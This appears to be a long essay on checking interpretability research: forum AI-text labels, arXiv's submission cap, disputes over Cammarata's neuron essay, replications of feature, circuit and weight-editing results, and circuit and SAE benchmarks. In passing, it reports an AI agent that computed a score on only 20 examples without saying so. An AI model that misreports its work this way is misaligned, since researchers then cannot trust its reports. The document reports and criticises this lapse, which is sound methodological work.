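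The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a small amount of AI text would not be labeled. Authors can save a draft, wait a few seconds and see which label it would get. Authors who disagree with the label can email the moderators or report their own post with an explanation.

This approach is gentler than LessWrong's because an author with a mistaken score gets a label instead of losing the post. It is also harder to avoid than voluntary disclosure. The moderators say Pangram was remarkably accurate when they used it internally, but they give no error rate. They would have had trouble measuring one, since they couldn't count the AI text that fooled both them and Pangram.

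Readers disagreed about what the labels are for. One valued contact with another person, so they wanted to know whose words they were reading, and they were content to let votes sort out bad research. Another thought that restating a model's faulty reasoning in one's own words was worse than publishing AI prose that someone had checked. Someone deciding whether to trust a measurement should probably side with the second reader and treat the label as minor information.

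### Preprints, workshops and journals

On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv calls the cap a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

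Few people working alone finish more than two papers a month, so the cap should rarely affect them, but they may have trouble with endorsement. Someone submitting to a field for the first time generally needs an established arXiv author in that field to vouch for them. The endorser checks whether the work belongs in the field but does not review it. A participant in a mentoring programme can ask their mentor. Someone without contacts has to write to strangers, who can agree more easily if they can read a short post by that person and see how they responded to criticism.

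A preprint on arXiv is easier to cite than a forum post, and its earlier versions stay available. When Heap and colleagues changed the title of their study of random networks, readers could still find the version with the old title. But arXiv has no comment section, so a reader who finds an error has to point it out elsewhere, and other readers of the preprint may never see the criticism.

Workshops at machine-learning conferences accept short papers and usually decide within weeks. The reviews can be brief, but the reviewers know the subject. Authors can usually submit a longer version to a journal afterwards. For someone without a mentor, a workshop is often the easiest way to get an expert to read a whole paper.

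TMLR takes longer and reviews papers more thoroughly. It asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. A paper doesn't need to be a major advance, so TMLR is a good place for replications, negative results and careful tests of a single method. The field's main survey of open questions, by Sharkey and colleagues, appeared there in September 2025, with a link to the public record of its review. Peer reviewers rarely rerun all the experiments, so a published paper may still contain a bug that can be found only by running the code.

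### The reception of an essay about neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* got more attention in a week than most peer-reviewed interpretability papers ever do. Cammarata had worked at OpenAI on the early research that persuaded many people that neurons, the individual units inside a network's MLP layers, are hard to interpret. The usual explanation was superposition, which means that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same one. He argued in the essay that the field, including him, had misread the evidence.

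The best-known example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. According to Cammarata, it detects a V shape that both share. He attributes the confusing neurons in the model's late layers to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data, he found 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

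He also examined neurons in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), about 90% seemed to have one main function, and only 2 to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. The essay is presented as informal and as a working hypothesis. It was nearly 26,000 words long, and no journal had reviewed it.

Public reaction was quick and often extravagant. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that a researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history". OpenAI had been discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during those talks,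 so his praise was not a disinterested review.

Specialists objected within days. The fullest account of their objections is a news summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026):

- Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier.
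- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.
- Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. A headline in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that, in his view, it stretches the word "readable" too far.

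Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because someone might correctly describe the main function of nearly every neuron and still not know how thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata accepted part of this criticism, saying that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that the importance of combinations of neurons was still an open question.

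As summarised, the three objections concern the strength of the evidence, the importance of the result and the impression it gives, and none identifies an error in a particular measurement. Experts can judge these after an hour or two of reading, whereas checking whether 90% of neurons have one main job requires a definition of "one main job", a random sample of neurons and people or models to label them.

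On 10 November, less than four weeks after the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more of the material for such a test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The paper gives the methods and results of Goodfire's work on language models, including a comparison with random directions. In one experiment, the researchers kept only the most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. In the selected experts of a mixture-of-experts model, keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons (7.8%) raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

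### A test by an unknown group

On 28 November, inneratom-ai (2026) published its first LessWrong post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model, so inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open-weight models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they looked for the smallest share of neurons that kept the increase in error to 2.9%.

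In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of models that don't use a mixture-of-experts design, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

The group inneratom-ai also questioned Goodfire's main figure, that the model kept only 7.8% of its active neurons. That figure left out the shared expert, which processes every token and which Goodfire had left untouched. With the shared expert's neurons included, the model kept about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same limit.

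The title claims more than the results show. The experiment measures how many neurons a model needs, not whether each has a single function, and a large model could use many neurons that are all easy to understand. inneratom-ai said they would test the 90% claim in a later study.

The fixed limit of 2.9% may also account for part of the increase. Larger models usually make smaller errors, so the same percentage allows them a smaller absolute rise. If the error is 3.0 in a small model and 2.0 in a large one, the limits are 0.087 and 0.058. Repeating the test with the same absolute rise for every model would show how much this matters.

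A good reviewer would ask these questions, and the post explicitly invited criticism, especially from Goodfire. A day later it had 1 point and no comments. This doesn't prove that readers ignored it because the authors were unknown, since a day is a short time and 28 November was the Saturday after Thanksgiving. In another response, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked among other things whether the findings apply to companies' unpublished architectures. That post received 7 points and also had no comments. Africa's summary of the original essay, which carried a warning that it might contain misunderstandings, received 80 points.

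Cammarata had advantages that an unknown author with the same evidence would lack. He could say he had helped establish the view he was rejecting. He had colleagues who could finish a technical paper within weeks, and a journalist interviewed him the day after the essay attracted wide attention. His reputation brought him critics as well as admirers. An unknown author is less likely to receive exaggerated praise, but also less likely to hear from Potts, Hilton or Nanda.

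### What comments catch and miss

Public comment works best on errors that a reader can see in a formula or expose with one small experiment. Comments led to the correction of the k-means result, for example, because the author had published the code. Readers of other posts suggested a better measure for the logit lens and a control question for an introspection test. Readers are also good at pointing out earlier work, because only one of them has to remember it.

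Public criticism is much less likely to catch mistakes hidden in the data or in a long chain of processing steps. In the study by Bai and colleagues, a human judge with a checklist did not notice that an agent had calculated a score on only 20 examples. A forum reader, who has no duty to check anything, will probably spend less time than that judge. Long posts are also hard to check. Cammarata's essay takes about an hour to read and its evidence takes much longer to examine, so many people will respond to the title or to someone else's summary.

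A post that draws no objections may be correct, or nobody competent may have read it. To find out, authors can ask a few people directly whether they have looked at the method. A reader rerunning the notebook and getting the same number is useful evidence, unlike 50 votes from people who enjoyed the post.

### Making a claim easy to check

A newcomer can't do much about reputation, but can make a result easier to criticize. The first paragraph should state the claim, including the model, the size of the effect and the comparison. A write-up of the layer-repetition result could begin: "Repeating layer 33 of Qwen3.5-27B raised its score on 139 emotion questions by 0.095. I used the same questions to choose the layer, so the true gain may be smaller." A critic who reads only those two sentences would know to test the same layer on new questions.

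The post should link to a script that reproduces the main number, preferably in a few minutes on a free or inexpensive graphics card. If the full experiment is too large, the script can run a smaller version or recalculate the result from saved outputs. Publishing the output for every prompt lets readers check for truncated answers or repeated examples.

If the author wrote down in advance which result would count against the claim, the post should include that too, so a sceptical reader has a specific test to run.

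General requests for feedback are easy to ignore, so it is better to send someone who has worked on the method one question, such as "Does leaving out the shared expert make this comparison unfair?" That person can answer in two minutes without reading the whole post. A Discord group is a good place for such questions before publication, when a mistake is still easy to fix. The author should copy any important answer into the post, with credit, since later readers won't find it in the chat.

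When someone finds an error, the author should correct it at the top of the post and keep the old version in a comment or an appendix. Readers can see what changed, and people who cited the old number can check whether their conclusions still hold. If the result holds up after a few weeks of criticism, the author can post a preprint as a stable version and submit it to a workshop or TMLR for expert review, which the forum may not have provided.

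## Replicating a published result

Comments on a post rarely uncover a mistake in its data or code, so someone eventually has to run the experiment again. There are three ways to do this, and a failure means something different in each. Researchers can rerun the original code on the original data, which they usually call reproduction. They can test the claim on the same model with new code or new prompts. Or they can test it on another model to find out how far it extends.

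| Test | What a failure may show | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the original code | An unreported setting, a changed library or a wrong number in the write-up | Bugs and badly chosen prompts, which the rerun repeats |
| Test the claim afresh on the same model | A bug in either version, or an effect that depends on the original prompts | Whether other models behave the same way |
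| Test the claim on another model | A limit on how far the claim extends, or unsuitable settings for the new model | Whether the explanation is right, if a rival explanation predicts the same result |

The agent that scored an acronym circuit on only 20 examples had working code, but rerunning it would have tested the circuit on the same 20. Switching to a different model can also leave the original result untested. The logit lens produced little of use on GPT-Neo, but this didn't make nostalgebraist's charts of GPT-2 wrong. Most of the hobbyists who followed Ng repeated layers in different models from Ng's, so their mixed results are weak evidence about Ng's own measurement.

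### Coffee features in Llama 3.1

In 2024 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features. Anthropic claimed that, in general, people can interpret such features and researchers can use them to steer the model. Nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), philosophers at the Munich School of Philosophy and the California Institute of Technology, tested both claims on Llama 3.1 8B instead. Through Neuronpedia, they used Llama Scope, a published set of SAEs with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

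The basic results held. One feature in layer 18, labelled as mentions of coffee, was active on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese. The team wrote sentences at each of Anthropic's four degrees of relevance, from unrelated ones about physics to ones about cappuccinos, and the feature's activity rose at every step. Strengthening the feature changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Suppressing it made the model complete a sentence about a Brazilian crop served at Swedish breakfasts with "100% natural" instead of "100% Arabica coffee". Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic text, and in late layers it had little effect.

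Other features behaved less well.

| Label of the feature | Layer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| References to coffee | 29 | It was also active on "coffin", and suppressing it made the model write "casket" |
| Morocco and related concepts | 18 | It was also active on "morsel" and "morals" |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 18 | It was active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone |
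| Climate change and its impacts | 15 | It was active on 96.67% of all tokens |
| Tennis and related terms | 16 | At strength 1, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and at strength 2 to tennis |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | 18 | The model's example of a bird changed from a hummingbird to an American robin |

The first four rows are mainly evidence against the labels. The language model o4-mini wrote the labels and evidently mistook a string of letters for a concept. A label like this would mislead someone who read nothing else, but the feature itself may behave quite regularly.

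The steering failures are harder to interpret. The team generated text with some randomness and a fixed seed, so the examples show only one continuation for each setting. If baseball and soccer were almost equally likely before steering, any small disturbance could have switched the output from one to the other. A more informative test would record the probability of "tennis" at each steering strength, over many prompts, and compare the results with those from a random vector of the same length.

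Ronge and colleagues also tested whether five coffee-related features in layer 18 had different functions. They chose ten terms to fit each feature's label and measured how active all five features were on them. They found no usable distinction between the features. In their table, the intended feature was the most active for two of the five sets of terms. Chance would give one on average, so the test can't exclude a modest difference.

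Ronge and colleagues picked these examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They argue that a method meant for safety-critical use shouldn't fail in ways this easy to find. That is reasonable, but the study can't show whether 5% or 50% of features have misleading labels. A random sample of 100 features from one layer would give a rough estimate.

How much this counts against Anthropic depends on universality, the assumption that different models learn similar features. The team adopted a weak version, in which features also depend on the training data and architecture. Claude 3 Sonnet is a different model, and Anthropic's largest dictionary had about a thousand times as many features as one from Llama Scope. In Anthropic's study, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary split into eleven narrower ones in the largest. A Llama Scope feature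 that mixes coffee with coffins might likewise split in a larger dictionary.

The study therefore can't show that any particular feature in Claude fails to do what its label suggests, but it is evidence against the general expectation that a feature's label predicts the effect of steering with it. Anthropic's researchers had already become more careful about this, describing automatic labels as hypotheses in a later study of steering.

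### Circuit tracing on GPT-2 and Llama

In 2025 Anthropic introduced a way to trace circuits with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate a model's MLPs using a sparse set of features. Each feature can contribute to its own layer and all later ones. Researchers then draw a graph of how the features affect one another on a single prompt. Two groups tried the approach on open models, but neither was independent in the sense used here.

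For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the company Goodfire chose a task whose mechanism other researchers had already partly described. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023 Michael Hanna and colleagues found MLP neurons that favour later years and suppress earlier ones, and the dividing line moves with the year in the prompt. Goodfire's researchers trained a transcoder with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens. They used the 1711 prompt to select the most influential features, then measured which years each one favoured when the prompt contained other years.

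The researchers did find features that favour larger numbers. But the one that contributed most to the answer "18" favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the prompt, so it could promote 62 after 1790. Another affected the answer only when the prompt contained 1711. A third favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. An unexpected feature favoured even numbers after odd ones and, in ordinary text, was most active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

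Goodfire considered the result a success for the method, with some unexplained differences. These are hard to explain because the researchers both replaced neurons with transcoder features and selected those features on one prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues had combined many prompts. A feature chosen because it matters for 1711 may well be specific to that year, which the researchers suggested as a possible explanation. Repeating the selection over all 100 or so years with the same transcoder would show how much of the mismatch comes from the choice of prompt.

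In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues at Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce did not use a transcoder. An MLP first calculates thousands of neuron activations and then mixes them into its output. Earlier studies had compared SAE features with the mixed output and concluded that circuits made of neurons were unwieldy. The team used the activations before mixing and got circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of scoring each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement, measured on sentences the team had not used to choose the neurons.

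They then repeated one of Anthropic's best-known examples on the chat version of the model. A model can name the capital of the state containing Dallas in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. Automatic tracing found 257 influential neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, matching Anthropic's categories: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

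The sorting is weak evidence by itself, because anyone who looks through 257 neurons for six known categories will probably find a few that fit each. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston. The steering results are better evidence, since steering a mislabeled group would be unlikely to change the answer in the predicted way. But the researchers chose one steering strength per group, from a range of −4 to 4, for this one question. They also steered a single "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions in their dataset, and for most questions they could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

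Arora and colleagues changed the model, the units and the tracing method together. If they had found nothing, it would have been unclear which change was responsible. But they found much the same steps as Anthropic, which makes it less likely that those steps were an artefact of the transcoder.

### Two explanations for group multiplication

A replication can also confirm every measurement without settling what explains them. One example comes from small networks trained to multiply the elements of a mathematical group. A group is a set of operations that can follow one another, such as all the ways of shuffling five cards. Multiplying two shuffles means doing one after the other and naming the single shuffle with the same effect.

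The conflicting peer-reviewed studies that Lan and colleagues describe examined these networks. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm for the multiplication in 2023, Dashiell Stander and colleagues proposed a different one in 2024, and Wilson Wu and colleagues unified the two in one framework in 2025.

Rerunning either team's code could not have settled the matter, because two correct algorithms for multiplication always give the same answers, so the network's accuracy is consistent with both. To choose between them, researchers have to find an intervention whose effect would differ between the two algorithms and apply it to the same trained networks, since networks with different random starting points might have learned different solutions. Several circuits can sometimes produce the same behaviour, so a replication that finds a different circuit refutes only the claim that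 the original circuit was unique.

### A frontier model that edits weights

The most thoroughly repeated result of autumn 2026 came from four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). On 2 November, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify what a small network had been trained to do by reading its weights. They also asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open-weight model, better at maths without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights, and its MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers concluded that language models will soon optimise network weights directly.

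The researchers published every prompt, reply and program, along with the networks and the edit. Maier (2026) writes in *Weight-Space Programming* that very few results about AI capabilities can be checked this thoroughly, and that an engineer at Hugging Face had already rebuilt the edited model from the logs and rerun its evaluation.

The blogger and programmer Simon Willison repeated part of the first experiment within a day. The MIT team had trained four networks to play simplified versions of classic video games and pasted each network's weights, about 17,000 numbers, into a prompt that asked which game the network played. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave the same prompts to a 17 GB model.

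| Game | Answer | Stated confidence | Time on the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Pac-Man | 72% | 46 minutes |
| Pong | Pong | 75% | 65 minutes |
| Breakout | Breakout | 88% | 52 minutes |
| Freeway | Still running when Willison published | – | – |

Willison had been using this model since August, so it could not have learned the answers from the MIT post. *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Downes, 2026) reports that Lex Toumbourou worked through the post's examples with Claude Fable 5.2 and found it much better at them than Claude Opus 5.5. Astra is therefore not the only model that can name a game from weights.

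It may also be less remarkable than it sounds. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, notes that the networks' inputs correspond directly to squares of the game board and have labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". With three lines of Python, Goedecke added up the size of the first layer's weights for each square and drew the result as a map. In Breakout, the agent appears as a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. Most of the maps are easy to recognise, though one reader disagreed. A simple control would be to remove the labels, shuffle the squares and ask the LLMs again. If they then failed, they had probably recognised the layout of the board and not the network's strategy.

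Willison's replication has no bearing on the Qwen result, because the two experiments used different methods. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, sorted the experiments by what Astra could do in each. When Astra worked from raw weights alone, the networks had only 17,000 to 172,000 weights. To fix Qwen, which has about 800 million, Astra wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of text or practice problems. Honnibal, who wrote the language-processing library spaCy, accepts the results but calls it misleading to present them as one ability.

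Later work made clear what Astra had done to Qwen. The model tends to repeat itself when it writes out its reasoning, and 93% of its answers to MATH-500 ran into the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one of each pair looping and the other not. The difference between the average activations gave a direction, u, that the residual stream takes when the model loops. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, describes the edit to each affected column of an MLP's output matrix as:

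new column = old column − α × (part of the old column that points along u)

With α = 1, the column no longer pushes the model towards looping. Astra settled on α = 6, which makes the column push five times as hard in the opposite direction, and applied this to 64 columns in each of two layers. In its own tests on practice problems, Astra used an edit along a random direction as a control. The control gave 12.5% accuracy, compared with about 9% for the original model and 55% for the final edit.

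Other people then measured the published edit again.

| Who measured it | Original model on MATH-500 | With Astra's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Barry | 7.0% | 50.9% |
| Syed | – | 52.1% |

The differences between the rows are small compared with a gain of about 40 points, so the number is sound. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) also includes a baseline the original lacked: ordinary training restricted to a few weights. Under the same conditions, this reached about 46% after minutes of training on one graphics card. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it reached 39.5%, compared with 6.7% for Astra's edit. Combining the two edits, with the trained one at half strength, gave 62.2% at the full token limit. Barry replaced most of Astra's search with a standard optimisation method that takes about a minute per run, and matched Astra's score while changing an eighth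 as many weights.

Goedecke had recognised the recipe as activation steering. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), at the University of California San Diego, support this in more detail in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*. They show that the edit is equivalent to pushing the activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the activations themselves. They also note that Astra's prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem. They credit Astra with one good idea, because its short invented texts gave a much more effective direction than Qwen's real output.

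The size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites a rerun in which the unedited model scored 44 to 52% at the same token limit with written reasoning off, its default setting. On that evidence, the edit made a faulty mode about as good as the normal one. The MIT team had said that the edit removed an obstacle rather than adding ability, and Astra could barely improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops.

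Critics' claims also need checking. Goedecke writes that the edit let Qwen work on problems for more than 32,000 tokens, but that was the cut-off for both versions. The edit let more answers finish before the cut-off.

All of these measurements concern the edit, which anyone can download. There is much less support for the separate claim that Astra can reliably find such an edit. Maier notes that the MIT team ran Astra once for each budget, and that the run with 25 batches produced a model that scored only 14.1%. Rebuilding the successful edit from the logs can't show how often another run would succeed. To measure that, someone would have to give Astra the original prompt perhaps ten times and report every result.

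### Planning a replication

The "say a capital" neuron finding would be a good first result to replicate, because Arora and colleagues have published their code and Llama 3.1 8B fits on a 24 GB gaming GPU.

1. Fix the claim and the deciding measurement. The claim might be that steering neuron 8079 in layer 23 changes the top answer from the capital to the state in more than half of the 50 questions. The researcher takes the steering strength from the published chart and writes down, before running anything, that 25 or fewer changed answers will count as a failure.
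2. Reproduce one number. With the original code and the Dallas question, the researcher checks that the unmodified model answers "Austin" and compares one probability after steering with the published one. If these differ, there is no point in going on until the cause is clear.
3. Change one thing at a time. The researcher first asks about other cities in the same states, then returns to the original questions with newly written code. Steering a few randomly chosen neurons from the same layer by the same amount would show whether any disturbance has this effect.
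4. Contact the authors before publishing a failure. They may know of a setting that they forgot to report, and a short script that shows the discrepancy will help them find it.

To replicate the result in a different model, the researcher first has to find a neuron that plays the same role, because neuron 8079 in that model is unrelated to neuron 8079 in Llama. They should search using half of the questions and test the best candidate on the other half.

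If the test fails on the second model, researchers should report that the claim didn't extend to that model under those settings. Only a failure on the original model would justify saying that the result didn't replicate.

### Why replications stay rare

Replications earn little credit. The lead author's announcement on X of the weight-editing result had nearly 10 million views by mid-November. The San Diego group's analysis, which included new experiments and public code, had 3 points and no comments on LessWrong. Some people will have read it on the group's own site, but the difference is still very large. Lan and colleagues observe that reproductions and small negative results often don't amount to a paper, so they are scattered across forum threads, chat servers and private messages.

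Unclear methods make replication more work. Some repositories lack the code for results in the paper, as Bai and colleagues found, and written descriptions can be ambiguous even when the authors list their settings. For example, Ronge and colleagues describe steering in their main text as multiplying a feature's own output, but in their appendix as multiplying the feature's vector by the chosen strength. The two methods differ whenever the feature is inactive, because any multiple of zero is still zero. AI agents can now do much of the rerunning, but somebody still has to work out which method the authors meant.

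Closed models also make replication harder, as Ronge and colleagues found with Claude. The MIT logs only partly solve this problem, because anyone running a new search for edits needs access to Astra.

Few of these obstacles applied to the weight-editing result. It was famous, its authors had released everything, and the edited model was small enough to run on almost any computer. Bloggers were therefore able to check it within days, whereas university, company and laboratory staff carried out the other replications described here. A typical forum post lacks these advantages, except perhaps a small model. Second Look Research aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place, which could include results too obscure to attract volunteers.

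## Infrastructure that would raise reliability

Volunteers check famous results, but few forum posts get that much attention. Shared tools, written rules and funding could make checking routine. The table pairs each documented error with the remedy most likely to have caught it.

| Documented error | Remedy | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means and SAE scores came from different formulas | Score both with one shared program | An hour or two | Exists |
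| Head 3 seemed important only under zero ablation | A standard set of several ablations | Minutes of computing | Software exists, use is voluntary |
| An agent scored 20 examples without saying so | New code written from the plan | Under 30 minutes for an agent | Research prototype |
| A report counted a circuit that retained −4.2% as support | A pass mark fixed in advance | Minutes | Anyone can do it now |
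| Code for reported experiments was missing | Run the code on submission | About an hour for an agent | Research prototype |
| A library update made scripts discard most of a batch | Fixed library versions and tests on loading | Minutes | Exists |
| The best of 667 configurations looked like a discovery | A registered plan with new questions | Less than the original search | Anyone can do it now |
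| A token limit created a large gain | A guideline to report unfinished answers | Almost nothing | Proposed |
| Two studies of group multiplication contradicted each other | A public record of what each claim rests on | Continuing work by volunteers | Proposed |
| Feature labels did not predict what features did | Paid replication on a random sample | Days of work | Needs a funder |

MechEvalAgent, the set of checking agents described earlier, found the 20-example score, the −4.2% circuit and the missing code. The other matches are estimates.

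### Benchmarks for circuits

A benchmark can show that a technique usually picks out the right components, but not that it did so in a particular study.

The most direct test uses a model whose circuit is already known. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built 86 small transformers of this kind. For most of them, they started from a short program that a tool called Tracr can convert into a transformer's weights. Most of the resulting weights are zero, unlike those of a trained model, so the team trained a more realistic transformer to follow the same program:

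1. Assign each step of the program to a component, such as an attention head.
2. Replace the result of one step with its value on another input, in both the program and the transformer. Train the transformer to give the same output as the program.
3. Do the same to a component with no assigned step, and penalise the transformer if its output changes.

Without the last step, unassigned components took part in the calculation, so the supposedly known circuit was incomplete.

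Each method being tested gives every connection an importance score. The method's grade is the chance that a randomly chosen true connection scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. On 16 of the models, the grades clearly separated two methods that had looked about equally good on circuits found by hand.

Models with known circuits are tiny and each runs only one algorithm, so a method's score on them may not predict how well it works on a real language model. For example, exact patching of single connections scored 0.28 on one of these models, below the 0.44 for random scores, but was the best method tested on the same task in GPT-2. A researcher can still test their own patching script on one of these models first, which takes perhaps an hour on a laptop. If the script misses the known circuit, it probably has a bug.

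The patching comparison comes from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, who mainly test methods on four real language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody knows the true circuits there, so they measure faithfulness instead:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

The score is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that would be right for an altered prompt. If the score is 4 for the full model, −4 with everything ablated and 2 for the circuit, the circuit recovers 6 of the 8 points between full ablation and the full model, so its faithfulness is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75.

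MIB measures faithfulness at several circuit sizes and reports two summaries. CPR is the average faithfulness, and CMD is the average distance between faithfulness and 1. Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7, and the best methods are often below 0.1.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) can mislead anyone who wants an explanation of the model. A circuit that perfectly copied the model would score 1, but one method scored 3.20 on a task in Gemma 2, probably because its circuits left out components that make the right answer less likely. Such a circuit scores poorly on circuit-model distance (CMD) because it doesn't match the model's behavior.

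A second track tests whether a method can find a known concept in the model's activations, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Published SAE features generally did no better on this test than individual activation values.

Researchers submit a method by uploading its circuits, which the organisers score on a private test set. For the indirect object identification task, this set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data, so a method can't succeed by memorising them. Entry is free and the leaderboard remains open, but *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only four teams entered the 2025 competition, with ten methods between them.

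The more faithful of two circuits can do worse on new prompts. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts, then tested each circuit's answers on 100 others. On most tasks, they counted how often those answers matched the full model's. Among circuits found by four automatic methods, the more faithful circuit did worse on this second test in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs.

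How reliably faithfulness ranks circuits depends heavily on what replaces the components outside the circuit. GPT-2's circuit for comparing years is tested on continuing a date range with a year later than the starting one. When edited versions of this circuit were compared in pairs, faithfulness scored the worse circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs if the replacements came from other prompts. With zeros, it did so in 53.4% of pairs, which is slightly worse than chance. In those pairs, the higher-scoring circuit gave a later year about 26 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit.

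The smaller reversals are less worrying. In the tests on edited circuits, when replacements came from other prompts, the wrongly preferred circuit typically lost only 1 to 4 points on the real language models, and some of that may be noise. The answer test also used replacements from other prompts, so it isn't a neutral test of zero ablation. MIB takes its replacements from altered prompts, so it avoids the worst of the problem.

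### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) scores SAEs on eight measures because good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features. Among the more than 200 SAEs tested, the Matryoshka design was slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at keeping separate concepts in separate entries. The full set of tests takes one to two hours per SAE, which costs $2 to $16 on a rented GPU at the prices given earlier.

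A scoring service helps only if every score in a comparison comes from it. Scoring the k-means clustering with SAEBench's code as well would have prevented the mismatch of formulas.

Some of the measures turned out to be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the tests in SAEBench, which Chanin had helped to write. One test, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as texts in which every doctor is male. It then removes the SAE entries most associated with gender and measures how much less the classifier relies on gender.

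Chanin tried this test on artificial activations with known features. A perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues had named this measure as one of two showing particularly clear differences between designs. When a related test, targeted probe perturbation, removed 50 or more entries, SAEs scored lower the longer they had trained.

Chanin also ran the tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For two single runs, the smallest difference that a researcher can trust is:

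smallest reliable difference = 3.93 × standard deviation between runs

On the most reliable test, which trains classifiers on 113 datasets, the difference needed to tell two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) apart was 0.008 on a score of 0.800. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 entries removed, it was 0.083 on a score of 0.094, so one SAE would need almost twice the other's score.

Random variation in training adds to the problem. Chanin trained four similar SAE designs from three random starting points each, and on several measures the best design was different for each starting point. Someone who trained each design only once would have picked a winner on those measures mostly by luck. Repeating the training makes a comparison at least three times as expensive, which matters more to a hobbyist than the price of the tests.

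### A standard research package

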